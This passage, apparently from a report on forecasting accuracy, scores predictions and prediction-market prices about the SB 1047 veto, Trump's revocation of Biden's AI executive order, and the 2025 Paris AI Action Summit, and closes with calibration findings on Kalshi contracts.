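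Commentators who wrote under their own names or for a publication were mostly cautious. The Letter Two described the bill as "far from clear sailing to becoming law". *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), an analysts' briefing dated 18 September, emphasised the opposition and noted that Newsom was still undecided. Neither gave a probability, so neither can be scored. The briefing made one firmer prediction, that AI companies were unlikely to leave California if the bill became law, but the veto made this impossible to test.

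### How the three approaches scored

| Approach | Chance of a veto | Brier score | Baseline score | Brier score if the bill had become law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | 15% | 0.72 | −174 | 0.02 |
| Incentives, with weight given to other views | 60% | 0.16 | +26 | 0.36 |
| Incentives alone | 80% | 0.04 | +68 | 0.64 |

Nanda's forecast scored best, but it would have scored worst if Newsom had signed the bill. The person who started the thread used the 15% base rate to raise a question and never gave it as a personal forecast, so scoring it as one in the table is a little unfair.

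One result can't show which forecasting method is better, because a method applies to many cases. Suppose one forecaster gives every bill as contested as SB 1047 an 80% chance of a veto, and another gives each 15%. By the Brier score, the first does better in the long run if Newsom vetoes more than 47.5% of such bills (the midpoint between the two forecasts), and the second does better if he vetoes fewer. If he vetoed 30%, the second forecaster would do better overall, but the first would still score better on the vetoed bills, and SB 1047 could have been one of that 30%.

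It is harder to tell whether 80% or 60% was the better forecast. That depends on whether the true rate is above or below 70%, and Newsom receives far too few comparable bills in a year to show which.

The base rate is hard to beat for ordinary bills. A forecaster who gave each of the 1,206 bills in 2024 a 15% chance of a veto would have had an average Brier score of 0.13. The difficulty is deciding, before the outcome is known, which few bills need separate treatment. A reference class chosen afterward relies on hindsight. For example, Newsom vetoed three of Wiener's bills that weekend, so a forecaster could now invent a class of Wiener's ambitious bills and find a high veto rate in it.

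### Betting against one's hopes

The second commenter was hedging, so the size of their bet reflected more than how likely they thought the bill was to fail. Someone who wants a bill to pass can bet that it will fail. If it fails, the winnings are some consolation, and if it passes, the lost stake is easy to accept. The commenter said that without this motive they would have bet in the same direction but much less.

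Suppose a trader believes a veto is 60% likely and would value a dollar received after a veto as much as $1.50 received after a signature. Going by belief alone, the trader should pay no more than 60 cents for a contract on a veto. With the extra value of consolation, it is worth buying at any price below about 69 cents:

(0.6 × 1.5) / (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69

In a thin market, one such trader can set the price. Manifold's prices come from an automated market maker, a program that sells shares from a pool and raises the price as people buy. In a simple version, the pool starts with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, which implies a 50% chance, and the program keeps the product of the two numbers constant. After a trader spends m units on No, the implied odds of a veto become (1 + m/1000)² to 1. A trader who thinks a veto is 60% likely and bets only on that belief would spend about 225 units,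 moving the market's implied chance of a veto to 60%. The hedger, who has the same belief, spends 500 and moves it to 69%, so everyone else sees a forecast 9 points higher than the hedger's own.

Other traders can correct the price by buying Yes, if they notice and have enough currency. In a pool ten times as deep, the hedger would need 5,000 units to have the same effect. Individual stakes could be large. On Manifold's main market on the bill, one account bought No for about 45,000 units of Sweepcash in a single purchase, apparently after the veto had been reported.

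Hedging by the bill's supporters pushed Manifold's price towards a veto, which probably made the forecast slightly more accurate, but only by luck. If Newsom had signed the bill, the same hedges would have made the forecast worse. Opponents who hedged would have bought Yes and pushed the price the other way.

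## Forecasts that Biden's AI order would be revoked

Unlike Newsom, who gave few clues about SB 1047 before he vetoed it, Trump said he would revoke Biden's AI order more than a year in advance. Forecasters therefore had to judge whether he would win the election and keep his word.

### The promise to repeal

Trump made the promise on 2 December 2023 at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, about a month after Biden signed the order. He said he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. His wording left it unclear whether "on day one" applied to both actions or only to the ban. At the time, he objected to the order on free speech grounds, claiming that Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor political speech.

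The Republican Party adopted the promise in its platform of 8 July 2024 but set no date for the repeal. The party promised to repeal the "dangerous" order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", in a chapter on the economy, between paragraphs on cryptocurrency and space (Republican Party, 2024). The platform opens with twenty promises that the party meant to accomplish "very quickly", and none of them mentions AI.

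People on both sides took the pledge seriously. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that a repeal would be good for Americans and innovators. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said it would feel like "going back to ground zero". The pledge also suited some of Trump's new donors. In December 2023 the investor Ben Horowitz had attacked regulating "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the order's computing thresholds, and said his firm would support like-minded candidates. In June 2024, Trump said that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million.

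There were also reasons to doubt that Trump would revoke the order. In May, the foreign policy think tank FPRI (2024) argued that the Trump and Biden administrations had overlapped surprisingly often on AI, and that this continuity was a guide to 2025–2029 regardless of rhetoric. Readers who accepted this argument might have expected Trump to rewrite the order rather than scrap it. But FPRI also listed the scope of executive action on AI among the administrations' differences, and the order was Biden's largest such action.

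In a June 2024 survey by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to a race for extremely powerful AI. That preference probably did little to constrain Trump, since AI was not yet a top concern for voters, as Fortune (2024) pointed out in July.

### The Metaculus forecast

The longest-running numerical forecast, Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), began on 19 January 2024 and concerned whether the order would be "revoked or materially amended" before November 2028. Thirty forecasters took part, about a quarter as many as for the site's question on SB 1047. The last community forecast, which is undated, was 88.5%, with a range of 82% to 95%.

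Scored on its own, an 88.5% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.013 and a baseline score of +82, but the community's baseline score was only 8.0. Most of the difference comes from early resolution. The question was due to stay open for 1,748 days, but Trump's revocation of the order resolved it after 367, so even a perfect forecast from the first day would have earned only 21 points.

Early resolution does not explain all of it, however. A constant forecast of 88.5% would have earned 17 points, more than twice what the community got, so the community forecast must have been well below 88.5% for much of the year. Removing its effect gives a rough average, by the same method as for SB 1047:

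8.0 × 1,748 / 367 ≈ 38.1

p = 2^(0.381 − 1) ≈ 0.65

The 65% average can also be split into the periods before and after the election. If the community forecast rose to 88.5% on 6 November 2024 and stayed there for the 75 days until Trump took office, it must have averaged about 60% before then. If it rose to 95% instead, the earlier average would be 59%. The main weakness of this estimate is that days before anyone forecast also score zero, so if nobody forecast in the question's first few weeks, the pre-election average was somewhat higher.

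After the same correction, the peer score of 5.4 suggests that the community forecast gave the outcome about 1.3 times the probability that individual members gave it on average, which puts the members' average near 50%. That average is geometric, so a few very low forecasts can pull it down a long way. They would have had much less effect on the community forecast, which Metaculus calculates as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

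### What 88.5% assumes about the election

Before November 2024, any forecast of revocation had to combine two cases:

P(revoked or amended) = P(Trump wins) × P(revoked or amended if Trump wins) + P(Trump loses) × P(revoked or amended if Trump loses)

If Trump had a 50% chance of winning and a 95% chance of revoking or amending the order after winning, a Trump victory would contribute 47.5 percentage points to the total probability. For the total to reach 88.5%, another president would have to contribute the remaining 41 points, which would require an 82% chance of that president revoking or materially amending the order. For a total of 60%, the pre-election average estimated above, another president would need only a 25% chance.

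| Chance of a Trump win | Needed under another president for 88.5% overall | Needed under another president for 60% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 37% |
| 50% | 82% | 25% |
| 60% | 79% | 8% |

The 82% is hard to believe. Kamala Harris was Biden's vice-president, and the Democratic platform, as GZERO Media described it, called for rules to keep up with the pace of innovation. She had no obvious reason to revoke the order, so nearly all of the 82% would have to reflect the chance that it would be amended.

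The long deadline made an amendment more likely, since a second Democratic administration would have had almost four years to make one and technical definitions in AI become outdated quickly. But a president can change AI policy without amending an earlier order. Biden did so in October 2024 with a national security memorandum that grew out of the order, as Tech Policy Press noted in an article marking the order's first anniversary. The Commerce Department could also update the reporting threshold without a new order. A 25% chance of a material amendment under Harris seems plausible, but 82% seems too high.

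Hardly anyone bet on what Harris would do. Manifold had a market, *If Harris is elected, will there be an executive order or legislation*, on whether she would issue an AI order or sign an AI law before the 2026 midterm elections, but it had only one trader when its creator cancelled it on 6 November. A Yes would not have settled the Metaculus question, because Harris could have issued a new order and left Biden's intact.

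The 88.5% figure therefore almost certainly dates from after the election. It implied an 11.5% chance that Trump would neither revoke nor materially amend the order in nearly four years, which looks too high given that he had promised to revoke it and could do so with a signature. Some of the 30 forecasters may not have returned to update their estimates, and they had little incentive to. If Trump acted on his first day, raising a forecast from 88.5% to 99% the day after the election would have added only 0.7 points to a forecaster's final score.

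### Election odds

The 50% in the example represents a close race, not a recorded market price. The election forecasts most relevant to the Metaculus question have their own problems.

The higher one comes from Metaculus' *If the 2024 US Presidential Election is Trump vs. Biden*, where 847 forecasters ended up giving Trump an 86% chance of winning. Combined with a 95% chance of revocation if Trump won, that gives an overall chance of 82%, or more if Biden might have changed the order himself. But the 86% applied only to a contest between Trump and Biden, so Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous after Biden withdrew in July 2024.

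The other forecast came from FiveThirtyNine, an AI forecasting program released in September 2024. In a test described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it gave Trump a 53% chance of winning, apparently because it was partly relying on articles about a race against Biden. Asked the same question about Harris, it gave her a 65% chance. The two probabilities add up to 118%, so at least one was wrong, and neither is much use for a forecast that depends on who wins.

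If traders thought Trump was a modest favourite, the 88.5% figure still implies almost the same chance of revocation under Harris. The 60% average is more sensitive to Trump's odds, because a 60% chance that he wins and a 95% chance that he then keeps his promise already account for 57 points. A forecaster who gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and the same 95% chance of keeping his promise should have put revocation at 62% or higher, even with no chance of it under Harris.

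### Kalshi's market after the election

Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on events for dollars, opened *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) on 9 November 2024, four days after the presidential election. Yes contracts would pay out if Trump repealed or modified the order before 1 May 2025. Trading totaled $38,220, more than twice the volume on Polymarket's SB 1047 contract in late August but a small fraction of that contract's final volume. Kalshi's page lists no past prices, so we can't use it to judge the market's accuracy.

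Kalshi's question differed from the one on Metaculus in three ways. Trump had already won, so only his behaviour in office was in doubt. He also had about 100 days to act, compared with almost four years on Metaculus, which should have made Yes slightly less likely. However, Kalshi's rules counted any modification, while Metaculus required a "material" one, so a minor technical correction might have meant Yes on Kalshi alone.

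Neither site tested whether Trump would revoke the whole order. If he had kept its security provisions and deleted the rest, both questions would probably have resolved Yes.

Kalshi also barred White House employees and anyone with material non-public information from trading. This excluded the people drafting orders for Trump's first day, who would have known the most about the outcome. Whatever the price was, it should have reflected public information, mainly the pledge and press reports about the transition.

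### Predictions by name

Three days after the election, Fortune (2024) reported that experts agreed Trump would keep his promise to repeal the order but were much less sure about the rest of his AI policy. Chloe Autio, a consultant who works with AI companies and government, wondered how he would choose between so many powerful advisers with conflicting aims. Elon Musk, for example, had supported SB 1047, while the vice-president-elect, J.D. Vance, opposed heavy regulation.

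The news site Verity later gathered predictions in Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?*, which lists 15 statements apart from the two pledges and a link to Metaculus. Twelve are dated between 6 November 2024 and 14 January 2025. All twelve point towards at least partial repeal, but none gives a probability.

The twelve forecasts amount to far fewer independent ones, because the speakers had all heard the same promise. One of them, Joel Meyer, expected the repeal because Trump and his team had said they would do it, and he saw no reason for them to have changed their minds.

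The other three statements are dated after the revocation, so they aren't forecasts if the dates are right. But the page's dates evidently don't always record when a statement was made. It gives 14 February 2025 as the date of a prediction by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips that Trump would revoke the order "by February", although he had already revoked it three weeks earlier. The statements' wording is therefore also needed to date them.

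Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, called Trump "President-elect", so he must have written between the election and the inauguration, which fits his listed date of 15 December. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, listed under 8 November, was also clearly looking ahead when he said there would "likely be a day one repeal". *AI Under a Second Trump Administration*, by the law firm Mintz, is listed under 14 November and mentions Musk's appointment to the planned Department of Government Efficiency. Trump announced that appointment on 12 November, so the listed date fits too.

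Law firms were generally vaguer than the individuals. Six days before the inauguration, Skadden still wrote only that the new administration "may repeal some or all" of the order. Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* (2024) observed in November that an executive order is less durable than legislation and can be overturned by the next administration, but this didn't predict whether Trump would revoke the order.

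| Source | Prediction | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Repeal on day one, "likely" | The order surviving 20 January |
| Roberts | Revocation in January 2025 | The order surviving 31 January |
| Fisher Phillips | Revocation "by February" | The order surviving into February |
| Mintz | Repeal of "most if not all", "likely" | Most of the order surviving, but with no deadline |
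| Skadden | "May repeal some or all" | Nothing |
| Clifford Chance | "Can be overturned" | Nothing Trump did |

Hammond's prediction was the riskiest, since every outcome that would have made it right would also have made Roberts right, and Roberts allowed eleven more days. A consistent forecaster should therefore have given the day-one claim the lowest probability, followed by January, the Kalshi deadline of 1 May, and a deadline in 2028. (This leaves aside the difference between revoking an order and amending it.)

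Hammond's forecast can't be scored precisely because he wrote "likely." If he meant 60%, his Brier score was 0.16, and if he meant 90%, it was 0.01. Roberts wrote "I predict" without a qualifier, which could mean anything from 70% to near certainty. Even so, both predictions were more useful than Skadden's because they included dates. Roberts's prediction would have helped a client decide in December whether to spend January preparing a report under the order, while Skadden's sentence gave no reason to choose either way.

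Commentators at universities were in between. The Maxwell School's *Himmelreich Speaks to The Register About Biden’s 2023 Executive Order on AI* (21 November 2024) described the order as most likely to be revoked, "possibly as soon as Trump takes office". "Possibly" makes this a weak forecast of timing, because it is consistent with repeal on the first day or in the second year.

### How much of the order would go

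Disagreement after the election was mostly about whether Trump would repeal the entire order. Mintz expected him to remove the parts on discrimination, bias and ethics but thought he might keep or even expand those on national security. The computer scientist James Landay expected the administration to roll back "some of that". In *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (December 2024), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepted that the repeal was "widely expected" but argued that several provisions were consistent with Trump's past statements.

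The strongest doubt on Verity's list comes from an unnamed speaker who could imagine the administration narrowing some of what the order had authorised, but found it very hard to believe that "they could really, truly eliminate it whole cloth". The remark is too ambiguous to score because it could refer to the order itself or to the policies made under it. It is wrong if it refers to the order, since Trump revoked every section at once, but it holds up better for the policies, some of which remained until officials reviewed them. Verity dates the remark to 27 January 2025, a week after the revocation, and if that date is right, the speaker can only have meant the policies.

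Metaculus users appear to have been less optimistic about the order's main requirement, which was reporting duties for AI developers. On a separate question, they gave a 29.2% chance that these duties would still be in place at the end of 2025 if Trump won.

Mintz was right that Trump would probably issue an AI order of his own. The firm cited press reports that Trump's allies were drafting an order requiring agencies to review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". Trump's order of 23 January required a review of actions taken under Biden's order rather than of AI regulation in general. Mintz also suggested that Trump might keep the security provisions of Biden's order, but he revoked them with the rest of it. That did not fully disprove the suggestion, because Mintz set no deadline and Trump could still have restored some of the provisions later.

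Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, but a White House fact sheet credited the revocation to his second order, of 23 January. The fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), said that Trump was "fulfilling his promise". Anyone who settled Hammond's day-one prediction from the fact sheet alone would have marked it wrong.

### How hard the revocation was to foresee

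The average rate at which presidents keep their promises would have been a misleading base rate for a forecaster in November 2024. PolitiFact's *Tracking Donald Trump’s campaign promises* (2025) describes a list of 75 promises for his second term, following similar lists for Obama, Biden and Trump's first term. Campaign promises differ enormously in difficulty. The twenty at the front of the Republican platform include ending inflation, preventing a third world war and cutting workers' taxes. A president cannot guarantee the first two, and the third needs Congress.

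Trump could revoke the AI order with only a signature, without persuading Congress, spending money or waiting for an agency to write a rule, and he could easily tell whether he had done it. He should keep promises of this kind much more often than his promises overall, but PolitiFact published its article a week into the term, too early to measure the difference.

Orders are easy to sign, but that did not guarantee Trump would act quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Executive-Order Marathon* (2025) recorded that by 23 January he had issued no explicit order imposing tariffs, despite saying he planned them for China, Mexico, Canada and others. The comparison is loose, because tariffs carried economic risks that repealing the AI order did not. But it is a reason to have given repeal on day one a lower probability than repeal at some point in the term.

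The other natural base rate is how often new presidents revoke their predecessors' orders. Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day, which shows that he was willing to revoke many at once, but calculating a rate would also require counting the ones he left in place. The rescissions also came too late to help forecasters. The Paris climate agreement was a better clue. Trump had withdrawn the United States from it in his first term and Biden had rejoined, so both had already used executive power to undo a predecessor's decision.

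After the election, 90% and 95% were both reasonable forecasts of revocation, and the outcome is only weak evidence of which was better. The AI order may not have required a separate decision, since Trump revoked it in a list of 78 rescissions that also covered immigration, health, climate and other subjects. Someone who had given each rescission a 90% chance would have an excellent average score over 78 questions, but the outcomes were not independent, because Trump settled them all with one signature.

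## What was expected of the Paris summit

Trump's promise to revoke Biden's order concerned a single act, but forecasters of the Paris summit had three separate outcomes to anticipate: leaders paid less attention to safety than at Bletchley and Seoul, the United States refused to sign the declaration, and the United Kingdom also refused. Before the summit opened on 10 February 2025, observers wrote a good deal about the declining attention to safety and, in the final week, some about a possible US refusal. They wrote almost nothing about a UK refusal. Most of what they wrote was advice or worry, and the few real predictions came without probabilities.

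### What France had already announced

Governments were already using the name "AI Action Summit" by May 2024. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes a promise they made in Seoul that month to prepare proposals "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France". In Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, explains why the word "safety" was dropped. She thought it tended to focus on risks and keep people from "being on the front foot", while "action" showed the public that governments were "not just meeting to meet". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety, which had been the subject of the summit series, was now part of the trust theme.

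Once the agenda was published, writers who said the Paris summit would focus less on safety were only repeating it. A forecast had to add something, such as how far the shift would go or whether the organisers' plans would hold.

The summit differed from expectations in several ways. On 4 February, Rojas (2025), in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*, reported that Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang would attend, but Beijing sent another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing. France hoped to raise €2.5 billion over five years for a public-interest AI foundation, and the partnership started with $400 million. Macron's office had promised "massive" investment along the lines of his annual Choose France conference, where companies pledged €15 billion in 2024. The summit's €109 billion was about seven times that.

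Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst who describes himself as ranked in the top 1% of forecasters every year since 2022, wrote after the summit that the amount of money put France much closer to competing with American companies than he had expected. In the same article, *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he called the move away from safety "apparent from the name alone". He wrote this in hindsight, but the documents from 2024 support it.

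### Advice, worry and one hopeful prediction

In the months before the summit, policy researchers mostly advised France on what to do. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July, Pouget (2024) urged Paris to sharpen its alternative vision first. In *The AI Safety Summit process*, written between the Seoul and Paris meetings, Whitfield warned of "a real risk" that governments would put economic growth ahead of AI safety. That warning describes what happened rather well, but it can't be scored because Whitfield gave no probability.

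On 26 November the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote to Macron that the summit would build on Bletchley and Seoul and help AI benefit everyone. The sentence comes from the thanks at the head of a list of recommendations, and is probably a courtesy rather than a forecast. *Can Europe get big tech on board at Paris AI Action Summit?* (Cole, 2024), a December article in Chatham House's magazine, set the meeting against fears that the EU was falling behind America and China economically. This fit the summit that followed, but the article described a mood and did not predict an outcome.

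The closest thing to a forecast of the summit's emphasis came in January from GovAI, a research organisation that had co-hosted a preparatory conference with the British AI Safety Institute. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, said that safety "remains a core component" of the programme. It raised the concern that the broader scope might dilute safety, but concluded that "a continuation of this promising track record is expected". The prediction was vague, and the summit's declaration moved away from safety instead.

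They were more accurate on specifics. They suggested that India's role as co-chair might make it the next host, and Wildeford reported after the summit that it would be. They also thought the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned at Bletchley, would probably come out on time. It did, though Wildeford complained that the organisers had pushed it into a side event.

### The leaked draft

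In the week before the summit, the newsletter Transformer published a full draft of the declaration, dated 30 January. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". But Nick Moës of The Future Society, a governance think tank, called a planned observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward".

The draft uses the word "risks" once, about "information integrity". It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments launched there. It never mentions the thresholds at which the risk from an AI model would count as severe, which were the subject of the proposals promised at Seoul.

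Transformer reported that few people expected substantial revisions to the leaked draft, and they were right. On 7 February EU officials circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) as the text "to be adopted". It adds a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI and replaces one sentence about other governance forums, but its paragraph on safety is identical to the leaked one. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, opens in almost the same words but replaces the draft's "XX countries" with "over 100 countries".

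After the leak, forecasting how the declaration would treat safety amounted to predicting that diplomats wouldn't rewrite an agreed text in a few days. A probability above 90% would have been reasonable, but it would have deserved less credit than a 70% forecast made in the summer of 2024.

### Whether the United States would sign

In January, Dennis and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the Trump administration would engage with the summit, "if at all". The leaked draft made the question much easier. Transformer judged that American officials were unlikely to sign it, because it stressed diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Transformer made this prediction several days ahead, and its reasons closely match the objections the Americans reportedly had.

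On 7 February, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including staff of the US AI Safety Institute. The cancellations were better evidence about Washington's interest in safety than about whether it would sign the summit declaration, since a delegation without safety experts could still have signed a declaration that barely mentioned safety.

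Two days later, AP's *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris* (2025) described the American position as unclear and quoted Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, as saying that Trump opposed "the very idea of global governance". He also thought France had widened the agenda so far that widespread agreement was hard to imagine. He was right about the Americans. Whether he was right about widespread agreement depends on what the 61 signatories are compared with. There were more than double the 28 nations behind the Bletchley pledge, but a large minority of the countries in Paris didn't sign.

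By the opening day, predicting the US position was close to reporting it. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) cited sources who said the United States was unlikely to sign the current draft, which the Biden administration had helped to shape. "Unlikely" is as hard to score as Hammond's "likely" because it could mean a 25% chance of signing, which would earn a Brier score of 0.06, or a 10% chance, which would earn 0.01.

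Some commentators who discussed an American refusal to sign were recommending it, not necessarily predicting it. Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* quotes the AI commentator Daniel Eth, who argued before the signing that the United States should not sign if the reports about the draft were true. He objected that the text left out dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

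### The British refusal

Bradley made the only known statement before 10 February about a British refusal. He told Transformer that if the final text resembled the draft, signing would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that "if so then the UK should strongly consider also declining to sign". This was a conditional recommendation, but he identified the link that mattered for a forecast, since a British refusal was much easier to imagine if the US also refused.

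Other informed observers focused on countries other than Britain. Dennis and colleagues thought that balancing American and Chinese priorities was perhaps the summit's greatest diplomatic challenge, and noted that China had not signed the Seoul declaration. China did sign the Paris statement, but Britain did not. AP's preview covered tensions involving Washington, Beijing and Brussels and mentioned Britain only as the host of the 2023 summit, while Axios mentioned only the Americans.

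The table marks what each source did for each outcome. A dash means no known statement.

| Date | Source | Less emphasis on safety | US refusal | UK refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Pouget | Recommends | – | – |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Whitfield | Worries | – | – |
| 26 November 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Recommends | – | – |
| January 2025 | Dennis and colleagues | Worry, but predict continued progress | Call engagement unclear | – |
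| Week before the summit | Transformer | Reports that few expect revisions | Predicts | Quotes a recommendation |
| 7 February 2025 | Reuters | – | Reports a possible sign | – |
| 9 February 2025 | AP | – | Quotes a prediction of trouble | – |
| 10 February 2025 | Axios | – | Reports refusal as likely | – |

Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration was the main surprise. Whether the United States would sign was an open question in January, but by the time the summit began, a refusal was the more likely outcome. Few people were surprised that the summit put less emphasis on safety, though GovAI's researchers evidently expected a smaller reduction.

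Public warning of Britain's decision came very late. On the morning of 11 February, Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* (2025) cited media reports that neither Britain nor the United States would sign the declaration as it stood. That afternoon, LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) still did not confirm the refusal, and Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions. Three days later, Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025) called the two refusals "not entirely surprising", but cited as the reason an event involving Vance earlier that week.

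Britain objected that the declaration did too little on national security, a weakness visible in the leaked draft. But governments that dislike a non-binding declaration can usually sign it and ignore it, and Britain had founded the summit series. A forecaster who gave the Americans a 75% chance of refusing to sign, and the British a 20% chance if the Americans refused and 2% otherwise, would have put the overall chance of a British refusal at 15.5%. That seems a sensible forecast for 9 February, but because Britain did refuse, it would have received a Brier score of 0.71.

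### A market on "weakening" safety

Camille Berger opened the one known market on the summit, Manifold's *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety commitments?*, before France postponed the meeting to February 2025. Berger suspected that it would, because France had appointed advisers hostile to regulation aimed at catastrophic risk, among them the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and had an incentive to join the race for advanced AI. A later commenter, claiming inside information, wrote that the organisers had invited very few safety-conscious people and that hope was "pure cope". The comment refers to the Chinese company DeepSeek's effect on the debate, so it probably dates from the last weeks before the summit.

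The market shows a 56% chance of Yes and only 183 units of play money. The price is undated, so it can't be scored as a forecast made before the event.

The criteria would have made the market hard to score anyway. Yes required cancelled or rejected commitments to equal or outnumber new ones. If the summit produced nothing and cancelled nothing, the market would therefore resolve Yes, unless the most-read mainstream article about the summit described work on existential risk neutrally or favourably. The commitments are also hard to count. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published safety frameworks around the time of the summit, while the French company Mistral, which had promised one in Seoul, did not. If Mistral's missing framework counts as a cancelled commitment, the answer is No by four to one if the other four count as new commitments, but Yes by one to nil if they only fulfilled old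 promises.

No prediction market or forecasting platform question about who would sign the summit declaration has come to light, though one may have existed on Metaculus, Polymarket, Good Judgment Open or INFER. If nobody asked, the lack of a forecast isn't evidence of what forecasters expected. They had little time to ask about this particular text, which became public only in the week before the summit, but a general question about whether the United States would sign any joint declaration could have opened months earlier.

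### How emphasis could have been scored

Metaculus had already asked forecasters to predict the substance of a summit, at Bletchley in 2023. The question, *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit make*, depended on whether participants would offer "concrete and meaningful commitments" on safety. It drew 43 forecasters and resolved No. Yet Dennis and colleagues credit the summit with launching the international safety report, and Mowshowitz credits it with securing commitments from the major AI companies. Either result could have justified a Yes. Forecasters on such a question have to predict both what the summit will produce and how strictly the resolver will judge it. A 30% forecast might mean that participants will probably promise nothing, or that they will promise something the resolver considers inadequate.

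RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance*, asked how many of those companies would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct. Only 15 forecasters took part, and the answer was one. A count gives a clear answer, but this one doesn't show whether the code changed what any company did.

Expert opinion would have been an unreliable way to judge what the Paris summit emphasized. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found that attention had moved almost entirely to competition, but also that safety was "baked into" the final communiqué. Mowshowitz complained that the leaked statement contained nothing about transparency or previous commitments, although the statement briefly mentions both.

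The declaration's text is a better basis for a workable question, such as whether it would mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or loss of control over AI. The Bletchley declaration had warned of "unintended issues of control". The version that EU officials circulated on 7 February mentions none of these dangers, so the answer based on that version is No.

A forecasting question about whether the declaration would renew the Seoul commitments needs tighter wording. Governments "note" the commitments in the declaration, and a generous resolver might count that as renewal. But in the same document participants "reaffirmed" their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance, so the drafters chose a stronger verb for the dialogue than for the Seoul commitments. A question requiring "reaffirm", "renew" or an equivalent promise to continue would have resolved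 No.

Counting words is more mechanical and easier to get wrong. The 7 February text uses "sustainable" six times, including in the title, and "safety" four times, including once in the name of the Bletchley summit. Whether "safety" met a threshold of four uses would therefore have depended on whether proper names counted.

The Seoul governments aimed to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds for consideration before the French summit. That aim would have made a better forecasting question because it included a deliverable and a deadline. From May 2024, a platform could have asked whether at least five of those governments would publish such proposals by 9 February 2025. A forecaster who expected France to lose interest in safety could have given a probability nine months ahead.

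## Accuracy over a larger set of political questions

Whether 20% was a sensible price for SB 1047 becoming law depends partly on how often events priced at 20% happen, which takes thousands of prices to measure. Researchers now have that many from Kalshi and from the 2024 US election, but neither set is about AI policy, which has few forecasters and outcomes that people often dispute.

### How often Kalshi contracts win

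Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. For each contract they took the last price before closing and, where there had been trades, the prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. They then checked how often contracts at each price paid out.

Events whose contracts had higher prices happened more often, and the average gap between price and outcome narrowed as closing approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often, a pattern known in betting as favourite–longshot bias. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. Small errors in probability can cause such large losses. For example, if a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on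 average, even though its price is only 2 percentage points too high.

A regression gives the size of the bias:

Y − P = α + ψP + ε

Here P is the price of a Yes contract in cents, Y is 100 if Yes won and 0 if it lost, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If prices were unbiased, α and ψ would both be zero. Across all subjects, α was −1.74 and ψ was 0.034. For politics they were −1.91 and 0.022, and the second number is too imprecise to tell apart from zero. A political contract priced at 20 cents therefore won about 18.5% of the time:

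20 − 1.91 + (0.022 × 20) ≈ 18.5

At 57 cents, the same calculation gives 56.3%. Yes contracts on politics were thus overpriced by 1 or 2 cents over most of the range. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a related pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders betting too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Markets on whether a government will adopt a new rule are probably often of that kind.

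If Polymarket had the same bias as Kalshi, correcting for it would move the 20% price on SB 1047 by only 1.5 percentage points. That is much less than the 5 or 10 points of uncertainty from the market's small size.

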